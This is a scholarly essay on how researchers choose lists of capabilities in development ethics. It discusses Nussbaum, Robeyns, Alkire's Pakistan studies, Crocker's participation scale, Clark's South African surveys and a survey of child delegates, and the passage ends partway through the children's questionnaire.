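
The omission is a little surprising, since Nussbaum's idea of dignity draws so much on our need for care. Her theory is less specific about the people who give care and whether they had any choice.

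Leaving care off a list of capabilities can distort a comparison between women and men. A study that covers paid work and leisure but not care will show that many women have less of both than men, but not the care they provide instead. It will also miss a disadvantage that men can face, since a father whose employer expects him to work until eight every evening has little real opportunity to bring up his children.

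The item on care is harder to interpret than most. For most capabilities, it is fairly safe to assume that a group that does more is better off. But a woman who spends forty hours a week looking after her parents may be doing what she most values, or she may be doing it because nobody else will. A researcher can't tell which from the hours alone, so the inference from group functionings to group capabilities looks weak here. It helps to read the item together with time-autonomy, because it matters whether the carer could have arranged her week differently.

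Work by another philosopher, Leahy, suggests that a defender of Nussbaum could repair the omission. *Choice, responsibility, justice*, her doctoral thesis on work and family in Australia, finds Nussbaum's approach more promising for thinking about care than theories based on choice and preference. Leahy still extends and restructures the list, then tests the new version on policies of extended parental leave, payments to carers, and shared care. She concludes that the revised list gives stronger support for justice in how care is provided.

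### Whether anyone has to be asked

The researcher in the city council example could satisfy all five criteria without speaking to any older residents. She could publish her list, explain that she based it on a review of the gerontology literature, word it for the housing committee, draw up ideal and practical versions, and check for gaps and overlaps. Methodological justification comes closest to requiring the residents' involvement, since someone could argue that no method is appropriate without it. But the criterion only requires her to justify her method, which she has done.

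Robeyns' own list is open to a similar complaint. According to Pomona College's notes, she and Nussbaum do much the same thing: they put a proposal to highly educated, mostly academic audiences, get comments, amend the list and repeat. The writer was not surprised that the two lists came out fairly close, and thinks the disagreement between Sen and Nussbaum is largely academic. The notes go too far, because a researcher who presents a list as a tool for one study makes a much smaller claim than a philosopher who says that every government owes its citizens the capabilities on her list. But they fairly describe whom the two consulted, and because those audiences were so similar, the agreement between the lists is weaker evidence for either than it would be if one had come from, say, hospital cleaners.

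In *Critiques and Debates*, the chapter of her book that deals with lists, Robeyns (2017) says she had earlier argued that empirical researchers should select dimensions in a way that minimizes bias. On this account, the criteria constrain the researcher's choices and were never meant to replace a vote. That is a reasonable defence of modest aims, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a researcher's blind spots are a form of bias and the people she is studying are often best placed to point them out.

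The chapter comes closer to an answer when it turns to policy. Robeyns separates the capability approach, which is a general framework, from the particular theories and studies built with it. She calls this distinction "absolutely crucial" in *The capability approach versus capability theories*, an earlier section of the book. The general approach cannot have one list because it serves too many purposes, so critics who demanded one from Sen were often asking for something it could not provide. A particular theory or study does need a selection of capabilities, and how to make it depends on the purpose of the work.

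As Robeyns reads him, Sen objects to a single list for all theories and applications, not to selecting dimensions. He wants people to take procedures seriously when they decide which capabilities matter. For policy, this means that the people a policy will affect should decide which capabilities count. Robeyns concludes that anyone using the capability approach for small-scale policy must draw on theories of deliberative democracy and participation, which the approach itself doesn't supply.

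She also accepts that people who agree that a poverty study and a theory of justice need different lists may still disagree about how to draw up either one. Rutger Claassen, like Nussbaum, would rely on philosophical argument, while Morten Fibieger Byskov would use a procedure. Others would start from the freedoms in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has the advantage that governments have already signed up to it. Robeyns sets out these options without choosing one for every case.

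Whether a researcher has to ask people which capabilities they value therefore depends on the purpose of the study. If the council only wanted to know how its older residents compared with those of other cities, Robeyns' criteria might be enough. If it meant to close two day centres based on the results, the residents should have had a say in the list. In practice the two purposes are hard to separate, because councils rarely pay for studies they don't intend to use. Researchers can do more than the criteria require, and those who later used them to draw up a list of capabilities for children did ask the children. A researcher who asks nobody has to say so when she justifies her method, and the residents can then object.

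## Alkire's studies of goats, literacy and roses in Pakistan

In *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), the economist Sabina Alkire studied three small projects in Pakistan in which women raised goats, learned to read or grew roses. The women said what the projects had changed in their lives and how much each change mattered to them. Like Sen, Alkire opposes a fixed list, but she thinks unstructured discussions have often missed whole categories of things people value. Her facilitators therefore used broad headings as prompts and let the women say what, if anything, belonged under each.

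Alkire wanted a procedure that development workers could use, because the "basic needs" approach had suffered for lack of one. Development agencies took up that approach, which had much in common with Sen's, in the 1970s. Alkire (2005), in *Why the Capability Approach?*, recalls that in 1984 the economist Paul Streeten was still listing its unanswered questions, including who defines needs and where participation comes in. Meanwhile, the World Bank, the International Labour Organization and others had hastily answered them in practice by counting goods and services for health, schooling, clothing, shelter and sanitation, which were cheap and easy to measure. She saw a similar risk for capabilities. Early World Bank papers on poverty reduction strategies used "capabilities" to mean health and education, leaving out freedom and such things as being able to walk around without shame.

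### What Alkire takes from Finnis

Alkire based her headings on the work of John Finnis, a legal philosopher who draws on Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. He is interested in the reasons people have for acting, which often form a chain. A woman might borrow money for a goat so that she can sell the milk, and sell the milk so that she can buy medicine for her son. If someone then asks why she wants her son to be well, she has no further reason to give and doesn't need one. Alkire and Finnis call reasons like this "basic reasons for acting". Her facilitators grouped them under seven headings:

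- life, health and security
- knowledge
- work and play
- beauty and environment
- self-integration, or inner peace
- religion
- empowerment

The goat and the milk don't appear, because they are means to other things. Alkire (2008), in *Choosing Dimensions*, illustrates the difference between means and ends with an imaginary village where people believe that good cricketers grow up to be more productive workers. A researcher might measure cricket skills there to test this belief, treating cricket as a possible way to reduce poverty, whether or not anyone thought it worth playing for its own sake.

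In the same paper, Alkire describes Finnis's account of human flourishing as objective but open to many interpretations. Knowledge, for instance, counts as a good reason for acting anywhere, but Alkire leaves it to the people concerned to work out, by reasoning together, what a woman in Sindh should want to know. She lists five ways researchers choose dimensions: they use whatever data exist, make assumptions, borrow a list that others have agreed on, hold continuing discussions with the people concerned, or consult studies of what people value. The Pakistan method combines two of these, taking its headings from a theory and filling them in through discussion.

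Alkire claims much less for her headings than Nussbaum does for her ten capabilities. The headings have no thresholds and do not oblige governments to provide what they list. If a group has nothing to say about beauty, the facilitator has wasted one question. Omitting a heading that mattered would be worse, because the facilitator would have no prompt for it.

### Three projects and a funding decision

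All three projects had support from the international charity Oxfam and from Pakistani organizations.

| Project | Place | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| Goats | Four villages near Senghar, in the province of Sindh | Loans for women to raise goats |
| Literacy | Khoj centres near Lahore | Reading classes for adults |
| Roses | The village of Arabsolangi, in Sindh | Rose growing as a source of income |

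The literacy course taught reading by sounds, in the style of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. Freire thought development should turn people from objects of other people's plans into subjects who shape their own lives. This matters for interpreting the results because a course with that aim is more likely than most to change how its students see themselves.

The projects had been running for some time, and Oxfam wanted to evaluate them before deciding whether to keep funding them. It already used cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's costs and benefits in money, and social impact assessment, which looks for effects on people, especially harmful ones. The philosopher David Crocker, in *Deliberative Participation in Local Development* (2007), observes that neither method gave the people in the projects much of a role. Alkire meant her method to supplement both.

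### How the discussions worked

The facilitators were educated people from the region who did not belong to the communities they visited. Alkire wanted them to behave in a "participatory manner". As far as possible, they dressed simply, respected religious customs, met at a time and place that suited the group, and encouraged quiet members to speak more and dominant ones to speak less. They also talked informally with the group before and after the meeting.

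The simple clothes and informal chat were partly a matter of courtesy, but Alkire argues that they also produce better information. She worries about what Robert Chambers, a writer on participation in development, calls "inadvertent ventriloquism", in which people tell a visitor what they think the visitor wants to hear. That risk is serious when the visitor reports to a funder. An informal approach may reduce it, but if the women knew that Oxfam was deciding whether to continue, they had a reason to praise the project even to a friendly visitor.

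In the first version of the procedure, the facilitator used the headings as an agenda. She asked what the project had changed in the women's health and security, then in their knowledge, and so on through all seven. The facilitators came to think this was too mechanical and perhaps stifled the conversation.

In the second version, the facilitator first explained that she wanted to hear about every kind of effect, good or bad, expected or unexpected. She then asked an open question about the valuable and negative effects the women had noticed. They discussed their answers by theme, whether or not the themes fitted the headings. Towards the end, she raised any headings the discussion had not covered and asked whether the women had anything to say about them. Alkire borrows Finnis's word "reminders" for this use of the headings.

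The change of order makes a large difference when comparing a local list with a philosopher's. Under the first version, the women would probably have found something to say about most of the headings because the facilitator asked, and their list would have looked like the facilitator's. The second version lets a researcher record separately what people raised by themselves and what they added after a reminder. It also makes silence more informative. If villagers never mention religion in an ordinary survey, it may not have occurred to them that the interviewer would be interested. That explanation is less likely if a facilitator has asked them about it, although they may be so used to lacking something that they still see nothing to discuss.

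The facilitators then encouraged the women to question their first answers, rank the effects by importance, and identify the values behind their ranking. Crocker's impression is that the women in a group did this through discussion, so the result was more than a tally of separate opinions.

The facilitators then made their own assessment of each project and compared the three. The headings helped here too, because goats and reading lessons have few effects in common and an assessor needs shared categories to compare them. Each group could comment on the report and influence it before it went to Oxfam. Crocker praises this step because outsiders who study a project often report to their superiors without showing the community what they have written. After Oxfam decided, the facilitators went back to tell the groups about its decision and the assessments.

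### What the women valued

The literacy classes provide the best evidence of what the women said. One graduate told the interviewers that women think of themselves as flower buds and don't trust what they see with their own eyes. "But we are not buds, we are mountains," she said, adding that she had tried to open her eyes and they had opened. Alkire classes this as a functioning she calls trusting one's own judgment.

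Another graduate, a mother, talked about a class on the word "food". The students were too poor to drink milk or eat much meat, but they learned that they didn't need to, because chickpeas cost only 4 rupees a pound and are full of vitamins, and carrots are as good for you as expensive foods like apples. Alkire thinks she valued the knowledge itself, as well as the better health and confidence she expected it to bring. The graduates also valued their friendships with one another.

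Crocker points out that none of Alkire's seven headings has an obvious place for relations between family members, friends or neighbours, and wonders whether the participants mentioned such things. The literacy graduates did talk about their friendships. A researcher could file these under inner peace or empowerment, but she would lose much of what the women meant. This supports asking the open question first, because the women could then talk about their friends without needing a suitable heading. It also fits Alkire's later condition that the people concerned must be able to challenge dimensions meant to guide policy and get them changed.

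Less is on record about the other two projects. One woman in the goat project thought that working together had given the members more power over other matters. She said of their decisions, "We sit together … and whoever gives the best opinion, we do this." The publisher's summary of a later edition of Alkire's *Valuing Freedoms* mentions friendship, being able to buy milk and shoes, and the scent of summer roses as the kind of information an economist should care about. The example of the scent presumably comes from the rose growers, and would belong under beauty.

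Alkire used the literacy graduates' remarks to illustrate what a functioning is. The remarks therefore give a good idea of the kinds of change women valued, but they don't show how many women felt the same way or how these changes ranked against others. They also can't establish what caused the changes, because a woman may credit the class with confidence she would have gained anyway as her children grew up.

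### The comparison with cost-benefit analysis

Alkire's book gives both a cost-benefit analysis and a capability analysis of each project. The sources available here, Crocker's discussion and the publisher's summary, include neither her figures nor the order in which each group ranked the effects. They therefore don't show which project earned the most for its cost, or whether the women's rankings would have favoured a different one.

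In a cost-benefit analysis of the goat loans, an economist would typically add up the cost of the animals, their fodder and the women's time, and compare it with the value of the milk and young goats. The literacy classes are harder to assess this way. Their most obvious financial return is any increase in what the graduates earn, so if few of them find paid work, the classes look like a poor investment. Alkire argues that people who had taken part in a literacy programme could fairly object to an evaluation that covered only reading levels, income and employment, because it would miss changes in their relationships and culture that they cared about deeply.

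An economist could include such changes in a cost-benefit analysis by putting a price on them, for example by asking the graduates how much they would pay to keep their new confidence. But the answers would partly reflect how poor the graduates are, because a woman who can't afford milk will name a small sum for almost anything.

An evaluator who adds the benefits people value to their earnings can also count the same gain twice. The ability to buy milk and shoes, for example, is mostly another description of income. Friendship and the scent of roses don't overlap with income like this, so Alkire's method adds the most to an ordinary evaluation by including benefits of this kind.

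Alkire's method gives a funder extra information but no formula for using it to choose between projects. If a project both earns well and brings changes that the women rank highly, Oxfam has an easy decision. If the roses earned more but the literacy classes mattered more to the people in them, Oxfam would have to weigh one against the other. Alkire admits that her method "did not treat in depth" how to combine the information to reach a decision. In her 2005 article, she says that knowing more about people's capabilities will never be enough to settle a decision without practical considerations, and perhaps questions of fair procedure too.

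### Crocker's scale of participation

Crocker thinks well of Alkire's method but asks how much power it gave the women. He notes that organizations use the word "participation" for almost anything, including arrangements that hide control by an elite. He therefore distinguishes seven types of participation, ordered by how actively ordinary members take part in a group's decisions. In the invented examples below, a funder is deciding whether to renew a loan scheme for goats.

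| Type | What ordinary members do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nominal | Belong to the group but don't attend | A woman is a member but has to work when the group meets |
| 2. Passive | Attend and hear what others have decided | She learns that the loans will end, and asks why |
| 3. Consultative | Give opinions to people who need not listen | An official asks whether the goats were useful, then decides |
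| 4. Petitionary | Make a request that the authorities have a duty to consider | The group asks for visits from a vet |
| 5. Participatory implementation | Carry out other people's plans, choosing at most the tactics | The funder chooses goats, and the women decide where to graze them |
| 6. Bargaining | Use whatever power they have to win concessions | The women threaten to leave the scheme unless repayments fall |
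| 7. Deliberative | Exchange reasons and agree on a policy that at least a majority can accept | The women and the funder decide together whether to continue with goats |

The scale measures how much people act for themselves, and Crocker doesn't claim that a higher step always produces better results. A petition or a hard bargain may sometimes help poor people more than deliberation, and either can prepare the way for deliberation later.

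The women in Alkire's groups were well past the first two steps, since they came to the meetings and judged the projects themselves. Crocker finds it harder to place them on the rest of the scale. They seem to have deliberated among themselves, but their relationship with Oxfam was closer to consultation, because they gave their assessments to people who then made the decision. He doubts that they thought they had a right to be heard, although Oxfam may well have felt obliged to listen.

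### Oxfam's hold on the decision

Alkire defines participation as a process in which the groups directly affected discuss, gather information, argue, and eventually make, carry out and evaluate decisions. By that definition, the women took part in the discussion and the evaluation, but Oxfam alone decided about funding. Crocker thinks Oxfam and the communities could have deliberated together about whether to continue, and arguably should have. He would also add "deliberation" to Alkire's definition.

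In *Deliberative Participation in Local Development* (2008), a longer version of his critique, Crocker also discusses Denis Goulet's way of judging participation. Goulet, a pioneer of development ethics, looked at when ordinary people enter a decision. They may help to diagnose the problem, list possible solutions, choose one, prepare to carry it out, correct it along the way, or consider what to do afterwards. Goulet thought earlier was better. Alkire's procedure starts late, after the goats have arrived. The women may have helped to choose goats or roses originally, but Alkire doesn't say. Crocker replies that timing isn't all that matters, because people can take part actively or passively at almost any stage.

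Crocker finds a more ambitious model in the work of Archon Fung and Erik Olin Wright, who studied arrangements such as the participatory budget in Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city of 1.5 million people. In this model, neighbourhood groups elect representatives to higher bodies, which share out resources, monitor the local groups and help those that are struggling. The state provides the money with few conditions. Alkire's three groups had no such links with one another and depended on an outside charity.

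Crocker's case is strongest on what a renewed project should do, because the women knew far more than Oxfam about what another year of goats would mean for them. The case is weaker on whether Oxfam should renew the project at all, because each group had an interest in saying yes and other villages that could have used the money had nobody at the meeting. Porto Alegre's system deals with this by bringing together representatives of different neighbourhoods, but it works within a single city with its own government. Oxfam would have had to create something similar for scattered villages that had little to do with one another. It could more easily have told the groups how it would weigh their rankings against the cost-benefit results and let them respond before it decided.

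### Language and disagreement

Crocker identifies a more practical failure in the meetings where the facilitators reported back. Alkire had wanted facilitators to use the local language as far as possible, but they spoke Urdu, Pakistan's national language, which apparently only some of the women knew. The communities responded in the local language. Crocker considers whether the women switched languages deliberately, to take control of the conversation, but he still thinks Alkire should perhaps have chosen facilitators who understood the local language. Otherwise, the women who spoke Urdu, probably the better educated ones, would have had more influence over what the facilitators understood.

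The report back was also the best opportunity to discuss the future, since the women now knew what Oxfam had decided and could set new goals. Alkire says they had the chance to do this but gives few details, so it is hard to tell how much they used it.

Crocker also asks what happened when the women disagreed. Alkire says very little about this, and Crocker suspects that they rarely did, because the members of each group were all women and were alike in other ways too. Including men, or people of different castes, would have made a joint ranking harder, perhaps impossible. That the groups seemed to agree easily is therefore poor evidence that a whole village could.

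But women have good reasons to meet separately. The economist Bina Agarwal studied community forestry groups in India and Nepal and asked why women were absent or silent. Crocker lists her explanations, which include rules that barred women from membership, housework that left them no time, men's traditional control of local institutions, and the expectation that women should be shy and soft-spoken. A mixed meeting in Sindh might have produced a ranking that looked more representative but mostly reflected the men's views. The women could rank the effects first and then take their results to a mixed meeting, though this would need a facilitator who could protect them if the men objected.

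Alkire acknowledges that she has not resolved "what to do when one agent's choice is contested". She also sees dangers in participation. A joint decision can split a community or require someone to act against her conscience. For example, a woman who objects to charging interest might belong to a group that votes to charge it. In the book, Alkire leaves the theory of public deliberation to specialists because she considers it "too important to be done improperly". As a result, her method is worked out most fully for groups that already agree.

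### From group discussions to national surveys

Alkire's procedure needs trained facilitators and several meetings with each group, which makes it hard to use across a whole country. For national surveys, she later proposed short sets of standard questions in *The Missing Dimensions of Poverty Data* (Alkire, 2007). The questions covered five subjects: the quality of employment, empowerment, physical safety, the ability to go about without shame, and psychological well-being. The main international household surveys had no section on any of these subjects, although some countries had added individual questions.

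Standard questions let researchers compare countries and see whether the same person is poor in several ways at once. Alkire chose the five subjects partly because earlier research had found that poor people cared about things like safety, dignity and peace of mind. Of the headings used in Pakistan, the five subjects include empowerment and something close to inner peace, but not religion or beauty. Respondents can't raise other subjects, so a woman who valued the friends she had made in a reading class would have no obvious place to say so.

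## Clark's survey of a township and a village in South Africa

David Clark, a development researcher, surveyed two poor communities in South Africa in 1998. His interviewers first asked people what makes a good life, and only then asked about particular things such as education and employment, much as Alkire's facilitators in Pakistan kept their seven headings in reserve. Clark compared the answers with the capabilities that Nussbaum and Sen write about.

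### Why Clark wanted to test philosophers' lists

Clark calls his approach "empirical philosophy". In *Development ethics* (2002), he complains that philosophers have thought hard about the good life but have not compared their accounts with the values of ordinary people, partly because they lack the tools and training to do so. He thinks a realistic account of development needs both philosophy and surveys.

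Clark criticizes Nussbaum most strongly. He argues that she took the 2000 version of her list mostly from Aristotle and other ancient Greeks, although she described it as an overlapping consensus reached through years of discussion across cultures. His argument understates what she learned in India, where women persuaded her to give property more weight. But she didn't survey people there, so she couldn't tell how many would choose the same ten items. Clark also objects that Sen's examples, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame, mostly concern physical and social life and don't give a full picture of living well.

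In *Visions of Development* (2002), Clark wanted to base a list of valuable capabilities directly on the values and experiences of poor people, which he thought would reduce the risk of imposing the views of foreigners or an elite. He knew this method was not foolproof, since poor people may have adapted to what they have, or may know too little about other ways of life to compare them. But he thought researchers should take people's answers at face value unless they have clear grounds to suspect distortion. Nussbaum is closer to presuming distortion, at least when people say they don't want something on her list.

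Clark also says that Sen favours letting people define their own list in this way. This is only partly right, because Sen wants people to decide after open discussion, in which they can hear objections and change their minds, whereas Clark's respondents answered individually.

### Interviews in Wallacedene and Murraysburg

Clark chose two places that differed in culture, race and occupation. Wallacedene was a new township about 30 kilometres from the centre of Cape Town, where most residents were black African migrant workers and their families who had come to look for work. Murraysburg is a small, isolated village near where the Northern, Eastern and Western Cape provinces meet. Most people there were coloured, the South African term for people of mixed ancestry, with small black and white minorities. Unemployment was high, and people often had to leave to find a job. Those with local jobs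 were mostly domestic servants, farm hands, contractors or municipal workers. Dawood's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Applying Fuzzy-Set Theoretic Poverty Measures within a Developmental Local Government Context*, ranks the Murraysburg district as the poorest in the Western Cape.

In March 1998, two teams of interviewers questioned 157 people, about half in the township and half in the village. Clark selected the respondents by random sampling. This avoids relying on volunteers or people recommended by a local leader, who may be more confident than their neighbours or more eager to please a visitor.

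The interviewers were experienced and specially trained to ask people about their ideas of a good life. Clark preferred individual interviews to participatory research in small groups, where powerful members can influence what the others say. Alkire's facilitators had tried to restrain such members. Interviewing people individually avoids the problem, but it loses what Alkire's groups could gain by questioning their first answers together.

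### Open questions before closed ones

Robeyns (2003), in her review *Visions Of Development*, describes a questionnaire with three stages.

1. The interviewer asked one general question about the things that make a good life.
2. The interviewer named particular things, such as education, employment and economic resources, and asked whether the respondent valued them and why.
3. The respondent rated a list of goods, services and capabilities as essential, valuable, unimportant or undesirable.

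Clark treats "do you value x?" and "why?" as open questions, along with the general one. Putting open questions first kept his own ideas out of the first answers. If an interviewer had first read out a list that included education, nobody could tell whether a respondent who named education would have thought of it herself. In the second stage, people explained their answers in their own words, but the researcher had chosen the subject.

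The closed questions let Clark look for consensus, because two people may both value safety even if only one mentions it. They also let him compare answers to the two kinds of question for inconsistencies that might be a sign of adaptive preferences.

If a woman doesn't mention schooling in answer to the first question but rates it essential when she sees it on the list, she probably hadn't thought of it or took it for granted. If she rates it unimportant, her answers are consistent, but Clark still can't tell whether she has considered schooling and rejected it or gave up on it long ago. Comparing the two answers can therefore help identify people who are undecided or who forgot something, but it is likely to miss those who have adapted completely.

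Closed ratings also make agreement easy, because a respondent can call everything on the list valuable without saying what she would give up for any of it. So if most people approve of most of Nussbaum's capabilities when shown a list, that supports Nussbaum's view less than if they had named the capabilities unprompted.

### Jobs, housing, education and income

The general question began, "Think about the things that make a good life," and explained that these could be things the respondent already had or things she needed, wanted or desired. Robeyns reports that people talked about jobs, housing, education and income and played down functionings such as being healthy. She does not give percentages or a ranking.

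Robeyns was not surprised by these answers, because she thinks the question is about which commodities people need for a good life, not what a good life consists of. The questionnaire she quotes uses the words "things" and "items", which do sound a little like commodities. A healthy man who is out of work has an obvious reason to answer "a job", and may not think of his health as a "thing". Clark's 2005 article includes an example of an open question about the most important "aspects" of a good life, which is closer to what Robeyns wanted.

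Qizilbash and Clark (2002) reported on a second survey, from 2001, in *Poverty, Vulnerability and Vagueness*. They warned that answers to open-ended questions can mislead because people cannot fully set aside their own situation and are tempted to ask for what the state might soon provide.

The "why" questions make up for some of this. People valued good housing for shelter and safety, but also for privacy, self-respect, peace of mind and pride. These reasons are much closer to capabilities than "house" is. Nussbaum's list includes shelter under bodily health, protection from assault under bodily integrity, and the social bases of self-respect under affiliation. Peace of mind and pride are harder to place on her list.

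### Coca-Cola, clothing and cars

Clark thinks Sen relies too heavily on two examples, bicycles and bread, to distinguish between goods, their characteristics, functionings and pleasure. So he looked at why people valued a wider range of goods and activities, some deliberately provocative.

Coca-Cola is the most provocative example. Its sugar provides energy, but it offers little other nourishment. Respondents said it was refreshing and quenched their thirst, and many valued it as a clean and healthy drink. Several said it helped with stomach ache, wind or diarrhoea, and one person treated migraines with it. But people rated enjoyment well above their other reasons for drinking it. Some mentioned the fizz and the taste, others said "Coke is best", and one or two mentioned the colour or the design on the can. A few said they didn't value it because it was unhealthy, addictive or too acidic.

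More than two-fifths of teenagers, of adults aged 20 to 34, and of men agreed that they drank Coke to be fashionable or to raise their status. The true figures may have been higher, because several respondents were reluctant to agree, and people don't always like to admit that they care about status.

Respondents wanted more from clothing than protection from the weather. They wanted to look smart in public, and several mentioned being able to dress properly for church. Younger people were keen to look good, attract the opposite sex and follow fashion. Several people said that clothes bring happiness.

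Clark also asked about cars, which can be compared directly with Sen's bicycle. Nearly everyone would have preferred to travel by car. Most people said the most important reason was being able to travel further, more quickly and more efficiently, but many also said a car would make them happy or fulfil a desire. Several thought it would win them respect from their peers. One teenage boy said cars are "faster" and "look better". Others mentioned comfort, safety, or not having to depend on unreliable public transport and unruly taxis.

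| | What it lets people do | How it makes them feel | How others see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | Quench their thirst with a safe drink | Pleasure from the taste and fizz | Fashionable |
| Clothing | Keep warm and dry | Happy | Smart, attractive, fashionable |
| Car | Travel further and faster | Happy, with a desire fulfilled | Successful, worthy of respect |

On Sen's account, the pleasure of cycling is a by-product of moving about, but for many people who drink Coca-Cola, pleasure is the main purpose and quenching thirst comes second. The categories are hard to keep apart, even in Clark's own summary of the reasons, which lists pleasure both as a characteristic of the drink, which "yields utility", and as a functioning that the drinker achieves. Likewise, a respondent who says he wants a car because it looks good may mean that it has an attractive characteristic, that it would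 give him pleasure and that it would let him impress his friends.

I don't think this refutes Sen's distinction, since one good can serve several different purposes. Clark thinks the capability approach can cope by counting valuable mental states as functionings. A more practical difficulty is how to code the answers. If a villager says "a car" and the interviewer doesn't ask why, a researcher could record the answer as mobility, happiness or status. Recording it as mobility would support Nussbaum's list, but recording it as status would not.

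### What Clark thinks Nussbaum and Sen leave out

Clark concludes that most people would probably endorse "most (but not all)" of the capabilities that scholars like Sen and Nussbaum put forward. In *Concepts and Perceptions of Human Well-being* (2003), he describes a common vision of development that is "not fundamentally at odds" with most of these capabilities. His 2005 article does not say which capabilities people would reject, but he does name what he thinks is missing: mental states, the material basis of life, recreation and status.

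**Mental states.** Clark thinks that writers on development pay too much attention to people's physical condition and too little to their state of mind, which for him includes excitement, relaxation, daydreaming and pride as well as happiness. An early version of Nussbaum's list had a separate item on pleasurable experiences, but by 2000 she had reduced it to part of the item on the senses and thought. She follows Aristotle, who held that pleasure completes an activity, like the bloom on a healthy young person's cheek, and that nobody can pursue it separately. Clark replies that pleasure can also make activity possible, since someone who is too depressed to get out of bed will not cycle anywhere even if she has a good bicycle.

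This is a fair point, but some of the mental states his respondents valued may not belong on a list of what makes life good. Some people drank beer or smoked to "forget problems", and others valued films and television as an escape from reality. In a note, Clark credits Mozaffar Qizilbash with observing that choosing escapism can be a symptom of poverty. If so, people with fewer problems might not miss escapism.

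**The material basis of life.** Many respondents regarded food, water and electricity as valuable in themselves, and Clark thinks they may have been right. When he explained the difference between means and ends to Isaac Dokter, a community leader in Murraysburg, Dokter insisted that water was valuable in its own right "because nothing can or will happen without it". Clark acknowledges that such reasons are clearly about water as a means. They show that water is indispensable, which is a good reason for a government to supply it, but they don't show that it is an end in itself. Clark is more convincing when he says that accounts of development should cover the practical side of survival more fully, since a municipality can learn little about how urgently people want a tap from a list that mentions "bodily health".

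**Recreation.** Clark visited several shacks that had a colour television or a hi-fi but very little good furniture, and his respondents attached great importance to sport, television and the cinema. Robeyns reports that Clark found recreation missing from Nussbaum's list, which is puzzling because her ninth item, play, includes enjoying recreational activities. Clark's 2003 complaint that most writers on development need to say more about recreation is easier to defend, since philosophers have written less about pastimes such as watching football than about voting.

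The "why" questions were especially useful because they could separate people who had no interest in an activity from those who had no opportunity. Some respondents didn't value being able to play sport, while others said they were too old or ill, or complained that there was nowhere to play. A survey that recorded only who played would have missed these differences. But Clark sometimes reports views he didn't ask about. He says that most of the people he spoke to valued sport because it develops team spirit, then adds in a note that he neglected to ask them about this and thought it clear that most would probably value sport for that reason.

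Status seems to me the most important of the four omissions, because Nussbaum could not easily fix this omission. She could expand the items on play or health without changing her theory, but status is partly competitive. If everyone in Wallacedene had a car, owning one would no longer make anyone stand out. A government can secure for all its citizens the ability to appear in public without shame, but it cannot make each of them more admired than the others. Nussbaum therefore has a good reason to leave status off a list of entitlements, even if nearly everyone wants it. This means her list does not fully describe what people value, though she never meant it to.

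Robeyns objects more generally that Clark's book covers Nussbaum's papers only up to 1995 and uses her list from that year, although by 2000 Nussbaum had substantially revised the list and answered the charge of paternalism at length. Some of what Clark found missing may have been missing only from the earlier version. Property is a likely example, since it had little place on her early lists. Clark's 2005 article refers to the 2000 list, but he could not have tested his respondents on it because the questionnaire dates from 1998.

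### Clark's reasons for trusting the answers

Clark found little evidence that deprivation or indoctrination had distorted what people told him. One reason he gives is that the struggle against apartheid had left most South Africans with clear views about what they had reason to value, a "political consciousness" as opposed to a false one. This is plausible for housing and jobs, which people had fought over in public for decades. It is less convincing for matters that the struggle did less to bring into the open, such as how a husband treats his wife, because someone can be angry about segregation and still take it for granted that women do all the housework.

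Political awareness can also affect answers because, as Clark recognizes, people may answer in the hope of getting resources from the government. In 1998, four years after South Africa's first democratic election, a respondent who asked for a house may have been thinking partly about what the new government might build.

Clark also points out that other studies, in southern Africa and elsewhere, produced similar results, so it is unlikely that his interviewers got an odd set of answers. The similarity is weaker evidence against adaptation, because poor people in different countries may have got used to lacking the same things.

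The demand for cars seems better evidence on that point, although Clark does not use it this way. Many of his respondents could not even consider buying a car, yet nearly all of them would have preferred one to a bicycle. They had evidently not stopped wanting consumer goods they couldn't get, though they may have resigned themselves to lacking political influence or equality at home.

Companies may also have created some of these wants. Coca-Cola advertised heavily in many poor countries, and Clark thinks its colour and logo are part of the pleasure people get from the drink. Most of his respondents valued advertising, usually because it told them about products and prices, while a small minority called it wasteful or misleading. Clark acknowledges that he can't tell whether those who valued Coca-Cola knew about its possible ill effects and thought it worth the risk, because the interviewers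 asked only why people did or didn't value it. The same limitation applies to his findings on alcohol. So the survey doesn't show that these were informed desires in Nussbaum's sense, even if deprivation had nothing to do with them.

### From two communities to a common vision

Clark says that perhaps his most significant finding is that most people appear to share a vision of development. The people of Wallacedene and Murraysburg differed in culture and in the work they did, so their agreement suggests that something more general was responsible.

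But people in both the township and the village were poor and had lived under apartheid, and many had to move to find work. Any of these could explain why jobs and housing came up so often. Clark did not include a prosperous suburb, where people might have talked less about jobs and more about health or free time, so the vision his respondents shared could be specific to people who lack work and decent housing.

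The sample was also small for showing that the two places agree. With about 78 people in each, a figure of 50 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. A gap of up to about 16 points between the township and the village could be due to chance, so Clark might have missed moderate differences. Because he sampled randomly, he can generalize to the residents of Wallacedene and Murraysburg, but not to South Africans in general or to people in other countries.

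How much people agree also depends on how generally one describes what they want. Nearly everyone may think housing is essential and still disagree about whether the municipality should spend its money on houses or a clinic. Clark's ratings would show that agreement but not the disagreement about spending.

Clark called for more empirical work to confirm his results. Robeyns could not recommend his book, but she agreed that the capability approach needed this kind of research and suggested that focus groups or in-depth interviews might have worked better.

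## Children's lists of capabilities

Clark put his open questions first so that his own ideas would not shape people's answers. A 2004 survey of children in Florence used the same order, and its published percentages for both kinds of question show how much the answers change once an interviewer reads out a list.

In *Children Conceptualizing their Capabilities* (2006), Biggeri, Libanora and colleagues surveyed delegates to the first Children's World Congress on Child Labour, which met from 10 to 13 May. The Global March Against Child Labour, an international campaign, was the main organizer. The team interviewed 104 of the 105 delegates, who were aged 11 to 17. Two-thirds were 15 or older, 59 per cent were girls, and just over half came from developing countries. Fifty-seven per cent had worked at some time.

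### Four questions about opportunities

Ten doctoral students conducted the interviews after a day's training, which included an introduction to the capability approach. They had the questionnaire in five languages, and interpreters or accompanying adults helped when needed. The team had tested the questionnaire in Italy and Nepal the month before and made it easier for children to follow.

The interviewers began with the child's background, education and, if the child was willing, work. They then asked four questions about capabilities.

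1. "What are the most important opportunities a child should have during her/his life?" The child could give several answers, and the interviewer read out no options.
2. The interviewer went through a prepared list of fourteen opportunities, plus any new ones the child had mentioned, and asked how important each had been in the child's own life.
3. After each answer, the interviewer asked how important the same opportunity was for children in general. The options ranged from "unimportant" to "very important".
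4. The child chose the three most important opportunities from everything they had discussed.

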